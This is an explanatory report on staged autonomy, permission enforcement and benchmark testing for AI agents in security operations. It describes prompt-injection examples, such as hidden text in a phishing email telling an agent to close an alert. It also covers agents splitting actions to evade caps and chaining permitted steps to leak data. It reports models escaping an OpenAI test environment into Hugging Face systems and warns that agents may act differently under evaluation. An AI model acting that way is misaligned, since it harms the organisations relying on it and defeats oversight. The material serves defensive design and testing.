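# Testing AI systems before expanding their authority in security operations: staged autonomy and verification of remediation

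## What security operations involve and what an AI tool can be allowed to do

Security operations is the work of watching an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for signs of attack, and responding when an attack gets through. Larger organisations usually give this work to a team of analysts called a security operations centre (SOC). These teams have long used software that takes small steps by itself, such as an antivirus program that quarantines a malicious file. They are now adding AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to plan steps and carry them out with software tools. An agent can investigate an alert, cut a computer off from the network, write a patch for a vulnerable program or clean a compromised server. Mistakes do far more harm in some of these jobs than in others, so before an organisation hands over more of the work, it needs to know how well the agent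 does each job and what happens when the agent gets it wrong.

### One incident, from alert to recovery

Suppose an employee in an accounts department follows an emailed link to a fake copy of her company's sign-in page and enters her password. That night an intruder signs in as her, finds a server that her account can reach, takes control of it through an unpatched flaw, and adds a scheduled task that will let him back in later. Security staff call such a task a persistence mechanism, meaning something an intruder leaves behind to regain access.

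Suppose a security team's first sign of trouble is an odd sign-in. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. An incident is an event that actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or that breaks security rules. The sign-in is an event, but nobody knows yet whether it is also an incident. Software usually notices such activity first. In the survey reported in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the security staff who responded said that alerts from endpoint security software, which watches individual computers, trigger a response from their team, and 77% said the same of reports from users.

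The next step is triage, in which an analyst checks whether an incident has really happened, how bad it could be and how soon someone must act. Some organisations pay an outside firm to do this at night. An agent could do the same check by pulling the employee's sign-in history and device details, then either closing the alert or passing it up. Agents are attractive for this work because there are so many alerts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts the load at more than 3,000 a day and writes that many organisations never investigate nearly half of theirs. But closing an alert is also an action, because nobody will look at it again if the agent decides that the employee is travelling.

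If the alert survives triage, an incident handler works out what happened, in what order, and through which weakness. The handler also has to check machines that nobody yet suspects. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can leave the intruder active elsewhere indefinitely. In the example, a good investigation finds the email, the other inboxes that received it, the server and the scheduled task. Nearly all of this work is reading, which suits an agent well. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, lists combining alerts, logs and forensic traces into one coherent explanation as a use of AI.

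Containment means limiting the intrusion, here by disabling the employee's account, blocking the fake site and isolating the server. A handler normally does the first two. Isolating the server may need a manager, because leadership often keeps the decision to shut down a critical service. Under NIST's guide, the organisation's policy should name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. The guide also suggests that organisations consider automating some containment, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, as long as handlers can still choose actions by hand. An agent could go further than automation with fixed rules by choosing which step fits the case.

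System administrators and developers then handle remediation, removing the cause and traces of the problem (NIST calls this eradication). They delete the scheduled task, change the password and patch the flaw. An agent with the right access could do all three, including writing the patch. If it misses the scheduled task, the intruder returns to a server that everyone believes is clean.

Recovery brings systems and data back to normal service. Administrators restore the server from a clean backup and confirm that it works, and the accounts department, which owns the data, helps decide what to restore first. An agent could plan the order of restoration, compare the rebuilt server with a known good configuration, or run the restoration. The Australian guidance allows automated recovery, but a person should approve destructive or irreversible steps, such as rolling data back. A rollback to the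 wrong date would delete invoices that the intruder never touched.

### Capability, authority and autonomy

An agent's capability, authority and autonomy level are separate, though people discussing these tools often confuse them. Capability is what the agent is able to do, such as tell a login with a stolen password from one by an employee on a business trip, or write a patch that works. Authority is the set of actions the agent may take and the systems it may take them on. The autonomy level is how independently the agent may use that authority, from drafting advice to acting without approval.

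An AI tool's capability, authority and autonomy can vary independently. An antivirus program has very little capability by the standards of a modern AI model, yet organisations let it quarantine files without asking anyone because its authority is so narrow. A very capable agent might hold the credentials to disable any account in the company and still need an analyst's approval each time. A good score on an investigation test is evidence of capability, but it is not enough to decide whether the agent should have access to the payroll server, or whether it should need a person's approval before using that access.

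Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* recommends setting a tool's autonomy level separately for each kind of action, such as reading data, sending email or deleting records. A group of actions with similar consequences is called an action class. In the phishing case, an organisation might let the agent read logs freely and disable ordinary staff accounts on its own, but require approval before it deletes anything.

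Limits on single actions don't prevent an agent from causing harm through many permitted actions, though. The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act* relays an example from Madhuri Chandoor, founder of PromptHalo, in which an agent gets around a cap on refunds by splitting one refund into several requests. The same thing can happen in security. Isolating one laptop has a small blast radius (the harm an action can do if it is wrong), but an agent allowed to isolate one laptop at a time can still isolate every laptop in an office within an hour. Joint government guidance from May 2026 covers how to set such limits.

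### Prompt injection

An agent working on the phishing case has to read the phishing email and logs. Parts of a log come from whoever connected, such as the username in a failed sign-in, the name of an uploaded file, or the user-agent string a browser sends. An attacker can use the email or any of these log fields for prompt injection, which means planting text to steer an AI that reads it. For example, the attacker might add white text at the foot of the email stating that the IT department has already cleared the message and that the alert should be closed.

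Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix doesn't work for language models. A model receives its instructions and the email as one run of text, with nothing inside it to separate the two, and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers can make an attack harder by marking the untrusted text or training the model to give priority to their own instructions. Blocking known phrases does little, because an attacker can keep rewording them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He advises designers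 to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to constrain those tools with ordinary software outside the model.

He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is workable for many products. A security agent, however, has to examine material from attackers, and under this rule it would lose nearly all its privileges when it opened a phishing email. The organisation can follow the rule and allow the agent that reads such material only to report, or it can let that agent take some actions and accept a risk that the surrounding controls have to keep small.

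### Acting wrongly and acting late

If the agent isolates the server when the sign-in was genuine, that is a wrongful containment, meaning a containment action against a legitimate system, account or service. The accounts department stops work, and suppliers may go unpaid. Waiting for approval when the sign-in was hostile gives the intruder more time. Nelson and colleagues make this point about teams that deliberately delay containment to watch an attacker, who may meanwhile gain wider access or reach other systems.

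A little arithmetic shows how the two costs pull against each other. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *W* the harm from acting against a legitimate system, and *L* the extra harm an intruder does while the agent waits. Assume that a person, once reached, would decide correctly. Acting at once then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting at once is better when

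*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

To use invented numbers, if wrongly isolating a laptop does 1 unit of harm (*W*) and delay does 20 (*L*), the agent should act whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 5%. If the machine is a payroll server and wrongly isolating it does 50 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 71%. The threshold also depends on the time of day, because *L* is larger at three in the morning than when an analyst is at her desk. This is one way to explain the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible, because such actions have a small *W*.

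Organisations seldom know any of these quantities well, and an intruder can use prompt injection to distort the estimate of *p*. The intruder can plant text that makes a real attack look harmless, or that makes the payroll server look infected so that the company's own defences shut it down.

Both harms, wrong action and delay, have been measured only roughly. For wrong action, Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* covers a study that Enterprise Management Associates compiled for the vendor Cequence Security. Of 202 technology and security leaders, 65% said agents had acted outside their intended scope and 29% reported measurable impact. The study covered agents of every kind, so its figures do not measure how often a security agent isolates the wrong machine. For delay, Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*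 (2026) reports a survey by Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor. Organisations took an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials and similar secrets, which may still work in the meantime, and 18.4 days to get a fix into production after finding a security issue in code.

### Why the pressure to delegate has grown

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organisations use its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reported that the project had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The company wrote that progress in software security used to be limited by how fast flaws could be found, and is now limited by how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them.

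Anthropic's figures for open-source software show a backlog in reviewing, reporting and patching flaws. The model flagged an estimated 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had carefully assessed 1,752 of them, and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be high- or critical-severity. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

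Anthropic attributed the low count partly to innocent causes, since the usual 90-day period for fixing reported flaws had barely begun and some projects patch without announcing it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in data that showed almost nothing patched, and objected that the company withheld the details others would need to check it. Anthropic also has a product to sell. It reported in its own update that its public model Claude Opus 4.7 had been used to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because businesses were fixing their own code. That figure counts patches, and a patch can leave the flaw in place or break something else. The backlog is still easy to believe, because checking a flaw and agreeing a fix with volunteers takes human hours, and the number of volunteers has not grown with the number of flaws.

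Attackers also have AI tools. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, warns that AI shortens the time between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it, and advises organisations to assume that someone will break in. Faster exploitation raises *L*, which strengthens the case for letting software act sooner even if the software has not improved.

### How much authority organisations already grant

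In October 2026 Illumio published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in its own news release. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70% said that AI now makes and acts on decisions for them that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation, or change a production environment, without anyone checking its work. Illumio sells software that limits how far an intruder can move through a network, so it benefits commercially from alarm about overpowered agents. The 70% figure is also broad, because it covers AI anywhere in the organisation and handing over one minor decision seems to be enough for a yes.

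Companies are much more cautious within their SOCs. In a survey by Darktrace, also a security vendor, 14% of security professionals said AI could act independently in their SOC, including some remediation. Another 70% said it could act only with human approval, and 13% said it only made recommendations. These answers are consistent with Illumio's, because a company can let AI approve expenses or deploy code while still requiring an analyst to approve the isolation of any machine.

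ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, has less commercial interest in the answer than Illumio, although it too sells courses and credentials in AI. It polled more than 3,400 people, again about AI in general. Only 36% said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before they happen. Another 26% said humans review selected decisions afterwards, 11% said humans step in only when alerted, and 20% did not know. ISACA released these results in March, seven months before Illumio's, and they make it hard to dismiss the vendor's finding as marketing.

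Organizations may never have decided to grant some of this authority. In the vendor-sponsored SANS survey of 444 respondents, Crowley found that 79% used AI or machine learning tools but only 36% had made them part of a defined SOC workflow. That leaves 43% using them outside any such workflow, where probably no one has written down what the tool may do.

Records of what agents have done are also poor. In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI reaches their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. In ISACA's survey, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident.

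## Dividing authority into levels and enforcing the limits

A record of what an agent may do must be precise enough for an administrator to configure software from it. "The agent handles phishing" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether the agent may delete mail. Two recent schemes divide autonomy into numbered levels, and both borrow from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard for grading self-driving.

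### Two scales for autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy for a SOC, and Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix (2026) also has five.

| Level | Mohsin and colleagues | Security Autonomy Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts read logs and block addresses by hand | Manual: a person does all the work |
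| 1 | AI ranks alerts and suggests steps, analysts decide | Advisory: AI drafts, a person acts |
| 2 | AI starts routine responses but waits for approval of critical ones | Supervised: a person approves every action first |
| 3 | AI acts alone and brings in analysts for exceptions | Conditional: AI acts within set limits, a person handles exceptions |
| 4 | AI runs detection, containment and recovery, analysts audit and set policy | Independent: AI acts, a person audits afterwards |

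The scales differ at Level 2. Mohsin and colleagues give the example of a system that isolates machines infected with malware but waits for an analyst if the machine is a critical server. That system would be at L3 in the matrix, because it isolates ordinary machines without approval. Buyers offered a "Level 2" product should therefore ask the vendor which actions run without approval.

They also attach levels to different things. Mohsin and colleagues give a level to a whole task, so finding phishing emails and removing them from mailboxes sit together at Level 3. The matrix sets a level for each action class within a workflow, and it has five classes:

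- Read: querying logs, tickets or mailboxes.
- Write: making a change that the agent can reverse in the same system, without a saved copy.
- Send: communicating with anyone outside the team.
- Spend: committing money, credits or computing quota.
- Delete: removing something that comes back only from a saved copy or by rebuilding it, if it comes back at all.

Classifying an action as Write or Delete requires checking whether it can be undone. Isolating a laptop is a Write, because the agent can reconnect it. Killing a suspicious process is a Delete, because this erases its memory, which may hold the only evidence of what the intruder did.

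Mohsin and colleagues also offer an equation for how much autonomy, *A*, suits a task:

*A* = 1 − (*λ*₁*C* + *λ*₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

Here *C* is the task's complexity, *R* is its risk and *T* is the analysts' trust in the system. Each is scored from 0 to 1, and the two *λ*s are weights. Trust is a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is.

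For example, permanently deleting email might score 0.3 for complexity and 1 for risk (invented values), with both weights at 0.5. If trust is 0.5, *A* is about 0.68, which falls in a gap between the published ranges for Level 2 (0.4–0.6) and Level 3 (0.7–0.8). If trust rises to 0.9, *A* is about 0.94, and the agent may delete mail at Level 4. With perfect trust, *A* is 1 however risky the task. That seems wrong for an action nobody can undo, because a good record makes errors rarer but doesn't reduce the damage from each one. The equation is a reasonable sketch of what should raise or lower autonomy, but a team shouldn't use it to set permissions.

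Most of the matrix covers governance, which Mohsin and colleagues leave out of scope. Each row covers one workflow and lists its levels, an accountable person, the gate (the point where someone approves, overrides or reverses an action), the remaining risk and its safeguard, the events that reopen the decision, and an expiry date. When a row expires, every level above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews the row based on the agent's record. A change of AI model also reopens the decision. The matrix is a way to record decisions, and its sample rows use invented values, so it gives no evidence about which levels are safe.

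### A worked example: removing phishing messages

If the email with the fake sign-in page reached 300 employees, an agent removing the copies would have to search mailboxes, take the messages out and eventually delete them permanently.

The earlier threshold for acting at once, *W* / (*W* + *L*), helps determine whether the agent may permanently delete messages without approval. If leaving a phishing message in place until an analyst responds does 5 units of harm (*L*), and permanently deleting a genuine message does 20 (*W*), the agent should delete only if it is more than 80% sure that the message is phishing. If it instead moves the message to a quarantine from which the help desk can restore it, a mistake might do 1 unit of harm, and the threshold falls to about 17%.

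*L* is the same for quarantine and deletion, because either one stops an employee from clicking a link in the message. Permanent deletion adds almost no protection that night, so it can wait for a person. Replacing deletion with quarantine therefore makes L3 defensible for the urgent part of the job.

Quarantining email instead of deleting it may not change the action class. The matrix treats quarantining a file as a Delete because restoring the file depends on a saved copy, which may be missing when someone needs it. By the same reasoning, quarantining email is also a Delete, but it does less harm, which justifies the higher level. Each row holds only one level per class, so quarantining and permanent deletion need separate rows. The quarantine workflow starts with a detection, and the deletion workflow could run monthly.

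An organisation might fill in the two rows like this, again with invented limits:

| Action | Class and level | Limit | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for copies | Read, L3 | Messages that share the reported sender, link or attachment | An analyst approves wider searches |
| Quarantine copies | Delete, L3 | 50 mailboxes per incident | An analyst approves the rest, and the help desk restores mistakes |
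| Warn employees | Send, L1 | Drafts only | An analyst sends the message |
| Permanently delete | Delete, L2, in its own row | Messages already in quarantine | A mail administrator approves the exact list |

The email security lead could be responsible for both rows. The rows might expire after six months, or be reopened sooner if the agent quarantines two genuine messages in a quarter, though whether two is the right threshold is a statistical question.

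With a limit of 50, the agent would clear 50 mailboxes and page an analyst about the other 250, where someone may click on the phishing email in the meantime. The organisation accepts this risk because the agent regularly reads mail from attackers. Without a cap, an attacker who persuaded the agent that a genuine warning from the bank was phishing could have it removed from every mailbox in the company. For workflows exposed to prompt injection, the matrix's default is L2 or lower for any action that is costly or hard to reverse, with tighter limits as the alternative.

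Many quarantines discard messages after a set period. If that period is 14 days, a message wrongly quarantined at the start of an employee's three-week leave will be gone before they return, so the L3 grant effectively permits the system to delete mail after two weeks. The period therefore has to be longer than people take to notice a mistake, and someone should occasionally restore a test message to check that recovery works.

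### What government agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) with five other agencies: CISA and the NSA from the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance covers agents in every kind of work. It recommends phased deployment, in which an agent starts with a restricted set of actions and gains access and autonomy as its operators come to understand its limitations. It also recommends that operators evaluate the agent throughout and use the results to decide when to expand its scope and when to withdraw autonomy.

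The agencies want operators to be able to withdraw an agent's autonomy, return the agent to an earlier version that behaved well, and reverse its actions. Each kind of rollback needs its own preparation, because a team that can withdraw autonomy in a minute may still need a week to restore email the agent deleted.

Two more of their recommendations bear on promotion. They advise testing agents at different levels of autonomy. This makes sense because an agent that did well while analysts approved each step has not shown how it behaves alone. They also warn that agents may act differently when they are being evaluated, so a good test result should be checked against how the agent behaves in service.

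On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed with a note about an OpenAI test. The company had switched off safeguards to measure its models' hacking ability. The models exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software, got out of the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. The agency still thought agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It advised starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and increasing autonomy only as assurance matures. It also advised requiring approval for riskier actions and having a way to halt the agent.

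### Low-risk tasks and fast attacks

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In the same month, the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, told firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that "operate at comparable speed to AI-driven attacks". At first sight, a bank can't follow both, because stopping an intruder isn't a low-risk task.

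The UK statement only asks firms to "consider" such defences, and a footnote explains that it is not meant to introduce new expectations. A bank that keeps a person in every decision therefore breaks no new rule. But it may still fail to stop a fast intruder, so the conflict is worth resolving even without a new rule.

Attacks can move faster than people can decide how to respond. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert the US agency CISA issued on 30 November, reports numerous incidents involving tools that use language models to automate parts of an intrusion. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites researchers at Elastic, a security vendor, who found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, quoted in Help Net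 Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), observes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

Not everyone thinks AI has changed much here. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues against fighting AI with AI, and points out that the WannaCry ransomware spread from network to network without human help, reaching an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. CISA partly agrees, stating in its alert that the new tools use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses. This is a good argument against buying an AI agent simply because attackers have one, but it does little to justify slow containment, because waiting an hour for approval would have been just as bad against WannaCry.

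The two pieces of advice fit together for many actions if "low-risk" describes the action rather than the emergency. Isolating an ordinary laptop for half an hour is low-risk even when the attack is serious. The Australian Signals Directorate's separate guidance on cyber defence similarly suggests that AI run several playbooks (prepared series of response steps) at machine speed while people keep the high-impact decisions. People do the slow thinking before any attack, when they approve the playbooks.

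Payroll servers and payment systems remain a problem, because containing them wrongly does great harm and an attack may take only minutes. The six agencies want human approval before any high-impact action, and a standing approval given months earlier seems to stretch that advice too far. An organisation can let the agent take a smaller step immediately, such as ending one suspicious session or blocking the server's connections to unfamiliar addresses, while it pages someone with the authority to isolate the machine. CISA urges organisations to name such people in advance, but some intruders will still complete their attack before anyone isolates the machine.

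The word "non-sensitive" is also a problem. An agent that removes phishing reads employees' mail, which is sensitive by any ordinary meaning. Taken literally, the joint guidance would therefore rule out the worked example and much of what the Australian agency recommends in its own cyber-defence guidance. Although the six agencies did not write this, the sensible reading is probably that access to sensitive material needs tighter limits.

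A team can wrongly rate an action as low-risk. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that in September the UK's National Cyber Security Centre proposed a framework for rating the risk of defensive actions and automating the least risky first. The safest actions are often those that only advise a person. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that more research is needed on how to prove that an action is low-risk. For example, blocking a network route that seems unused could cut off a customer who connects through it once a quarter. Chismon would like AI to help identify all the routes clients use, or every network call a program could make. Until someone can do that reliably, a team rating an action as low-risk is relying on its own knowledge of the network, which may be out of date.

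### Enforcing limits outside the model

Prompt injection can override an instruction telling the model never to permanently delete mail, so ordinary software outside the model has to enforce that limit, as David C advised.

Each agent should have its own account and cryptographic keys, so that administrators can restrict it and tell its actions apart from a person's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The matrix also gives an agent a separate identity for each workflow. Otherwise one account would hold the permissions of both phishing rows, and the agent could permanently delete a message while handling an alert. The agent must not choose which identity it uses.

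Credentials should also be short-lived. For a privileged action, a credential service can issue a key that works for one job and then expires. This limits what an intruder can do with a stolen key and what an agent can do with one it finds. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means that included reusing exposed credentials.

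A short-lived key helps less if the system checks permissions only when the agent starts. The six agencies describe a customer-support agent that keeps relying on saved authorisation decisions after an attacker has compromised one of its components. The attacker can then use account-management functions that should need a fresh check for every request. The agencies propose a central service that decides whether to allow each request as it arrives.

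Allow lists specify the tools, systems and network addresses an agent may use, and block everything else. In October NIST, the NSA and CISA recommended sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway that enforces such a list, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Their guidance is mainly for organisations that train and evaluate agents, but their advice to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations is just as useful in a SOC. The models in the OpenAI test got out through a flaw in software the company hosted itself, so the gateway needs patching and testing like any other exposed system.

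The system that carries out an action should enforce the approval requirement. For example, when an agent asks to delete 40 messages, the mail system holds the request until an administrator approves it. The agent never has a credential that can delete the messages directly. The administrator should see the 40 messages and the evidence against them, and the approval should cover only those messages. Otherwise, the agent could add messages that the administrator never reviewed. Cryptographic signing, which the six agencies recommend for authorised commands, lets the mail system detect changes to the approved list.

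Few products can hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run. Outlook separates permission to send mail from permission to read and change it, which helps with the Send class. If one permission covers both moving and deleting messages, the organisation can put a small service between the agent and the mail system. The service holds the credential with that permission and gives the agent only two commands, quarantine and restore. The organisation then has to maintain the service and protect it from attackers.

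### Checking the permissions in force

An agent's actual permissions can drift from those granted in writing. For example, an administrator might add the agent to a group during an outage and forget to remove it, or a product update might widen what an existing permission allows. Comparing the settings with the matrix catches some of these changes, as long as the team includes permissions inherited from groups and roles. The comparison misses errors in how the product applies its settings, so the team also has to test the permissions by trying the actions.

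The tester should use the agent's credential directly and leave the model out of it. If someone asks the agent to delete a message and it declines, the test has shown that the model was well behaved on that occasion, while the permission may be wide open. For the phishing agent, with test mailboxes and harmless messages, the attempts might include these:

| Attempt with the agent's credential | Correct result |
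|---|---|
| Quarantine a test message, then restore it | Success, with the agent's identity in the log |
| Permanently delete the message | Refusal |
| Create a mailbox rule that deletes it, or shorten the quarantine period | Refusal |
| Quarantine a message from a 51st mailbox | A hold until an analyst approves |
| Add a message to a deletion list after approval | Refusal |
| Approve the agent's own request | Refusal |
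| Repeat a permitted action after an administrator withdraws the permission | Refusal, even in a session that is already open |

The tests should include an attempt to shorten the quarantine period, because a product may block the delete command and still let the same account change the setting that decides when quarantined messages are deleted. They should also confirm that the permitted actions work, since an agent that can't quarantine anything is useless during an attack. The system should log each refusal and raise an alert after repeated refusals, because an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions may be under someone else's control.

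The team should repeat the tests after any change to the agent, the mail product or the roles, and on a schedule in case it missed a change. It should also record how long each mismatch lasted. If the tools can't enforce a limit and no manual check can make up for it, the organisation should follow the matrix's rule and lower the grant to a level it can enforce. These tests cover only the routes someone thought of, so the six agencies also recommend regular penetration tests and red-team exercises, in which people attack the system as an adversary would.

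### Chains of permitted actions

All of these checks can succeed while the agent still does something nobody approved. A chain of different actions is harder to spot than one action repeated many times. Suppose the phishing agent may read suspicious messages and look up links on an outside reputation service. An attacker injects text instructing it to copy a paragraph from a confidential email into a web address and look that address up. Reading messages and looking up links are both permitted, but together they send the paragraph to the outside service.

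The matrix helps a little here, because a lookup on an outside service is a Send, and an action that spans several classes takes the lowest of their levels. That rule works when a single command reads a message and looks up a link, but not when the agent reads the message at nine o'clock and looks up the link at ten.

A chain can also pass through other agents. In an example from the joint guidance, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. Other agents trust the procurement agent, and the logs look normal because every action carries its identity. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, because a trusted party misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. In a SOC, an agent that may only draft messages could get one sent by passing it to an agent that may send them.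 A receiving agent should therefore act only within the authority of whoever made the request, and the software that connects the agents has to enforce this.

Checking each request separately will not catch these chains, because each request is acceptable by itself. The central decision service that the six agencies recommend needs to record what the agent has already done. It can then keep a running total of isolated machines across all agents, or cut off outside lookups once an agent has opened confidential mail. The second rule would catch the copied paragraph. It would also stop the agent from looking up many real phishing links, so the organisation might let a separate agent, which sees only the link, do the lookups. An attacker could still hide a little information in the link, so the service would need to strip out everything except the site's name.

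An agent with ten permitted actions has 100 possible two-step sequences and 100,000 five-step ones, without counting variations in the messages or machines involved, so testers cannot try every chain. It is more practical to list the outcomes that the organisation would never approve, such as a genuine message becoming unrecoverable or mail leaving the company, and work backwards to the permitted steps that could produce each one. Testers can then run the agent in a copy of the mail system, plant messages designed to steer it towards those outcomes, and inspect the mailboxes and outgoing traffic afterwards. They should judge the run by the system's final state, even if the decision service approved every request.

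## Testing investigation skills on simulated incidents

An agent can stay within its permissions and still close an alert about a real intrusion. A team can measure how often that happens by having the agent investigate incidents the team already understands. No business system depends on the outcome, so the team can include attacks it would never allow on its live network and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

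### Building a simulated investigation

A simulated investigation consists of attack data, a known answer, the tools the agent may use and a scoring rule. For the phishing case, the data would be the sign-in, mail and server logs from that night, including the ordinary activity of everyone else in the company. The known answer would consist of the stolen account, the fake site, the server and the scheduled task. The agent would get a tool for searching the logs and have to decide what to search for.

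Test data can come from a recording. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through the kind of log-search system that analysts use. The system raised alerts as it would in service. The agent received one alert at a time and searched the logs without access to the correct answers.

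Testers can also stage the attack themselves. For *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) took 129 patterns from incident records at Amazon Web Services. Their software built a matching cloud environment for each pattern and attacked it from a separate account. Staging makes the answer key more reliable because the testers know exactly what the attacker did. But a staged attack can be tidier than a real one, and here the software compressed the timing.

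A third source is existing training material. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) adapted exercises from websites that train analysts, and *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used a public competition run by the log-software company Splunk. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) started from public recordings of attacks on Windows machines, then shifted the times and disguised the names. Its agents had to search 75,000 to 135,000 log records for signs of an intruder without an alert to start from, which analysts call threat hunting.

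| Source | The agent's task | Size | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajodia and colleagues | Answer questions about an incident, or judge an alert | 25 incidents with 229 questions, and 135 alerts | 11, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 |
| Begimher and colleagues | Judge an alert and report the evidence | 794 cases, 319 of them false alarms | One agent, model unnamed |
| Chona and colleagues | Find malicious log records | 26 simulated campaigns | 5, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 |
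| Kassianik and colleagues | Answer questions within a cost limit | 31 questions on two incidents | 16, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Close an alert or pass it to an analyst | 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack | Five common agent designs on one model |

### Scoring the investigation

The easiest way to test an agent's investigation skills is to ask questions with one right answer, such as which address scanned the network, and count the correct answers. But an agent can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *SecLog-Bench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models sets of log records and asked them to judge how far each attack had progressed and explain why. The best model was right 44% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four possible answers. Some of the correct answers came with faulty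 reasoning, which scoring only the answers would have missed.

The wording of a question can also change the result. In one example from Jajodia and colleagues, the original question was which address had scanned the network, and GPT-4o-mini named the wrong machine. When they first asked whether there was any evidence of scanning, it chose a better search and found the right machine. In another example, the original question mentioned a PHP file, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went straight to the answer. Without that hint, it searched for other file types and found nothing. Real alerts seldom come with such hints, so questions written by someone who knows the answer can make an agent look better than it is.

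Scoring an agent by the evidence it finds is closer to what a senior analyst would look for in a report. Begimher and colleagues had security engineers list the facts that a good investigation should uncover, then measured how many of them the agent reported. They separately counted facts missing from the original alert, so that an agent couldn't score well by rephrasing the alert. Agreeing on the list and recognising a match are both difficult. Two engineers' lists of new facts overlapped by 81% on average. Software matched the agent's statements to the list by looking for shared sequences of words. Its results agreed with those of human markers 91% of the time, but this method can reject a good paraphrase or accept a sentence that differs from a listed fact only by the word "not".

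The logs also have to contain the evidence. The cloud logs in that benchmark don't record which programs run on a machine, and the agent found only 18% of the new facts in cases involving malicious files, compared with 42% in cases of unauthorised access. The low score on malicious files is partly due to this gap in the logs.

A second AI model can grade the whole report, including the explanation. *SecRespond* (2026) uses an AI judge to mark incident reports against a list of checkpoints. AI judges are much faster than people but have measurable biases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) puts inconsistency caused by the order of the answers at about 40%, inflation of scores for longer answers at about 15%, and favouritism towards a model's own output at 5–7%. Begimher and colleagues tried using an AI model to match findings and dropped it because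 human markers often disagreed with it. Using an AI judge also creates a security problem, because the judge reads any attacker-planted text that the agent quotes in its report.

A team can combine the methods by using software to check the final decision, an evidence list to check whether the agent had grounds for it, and people to read a sample of the reports, including some with perfect scores. The team might also deduct points for unsupported claims. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) awards up to 40 points for reasoning and deducts 20 if the reasoning is unclear or unsupported. A penalty seems right for security work, where a confident but baseless report can lead an analyst to isolate the wrong server.

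### What agents have scored

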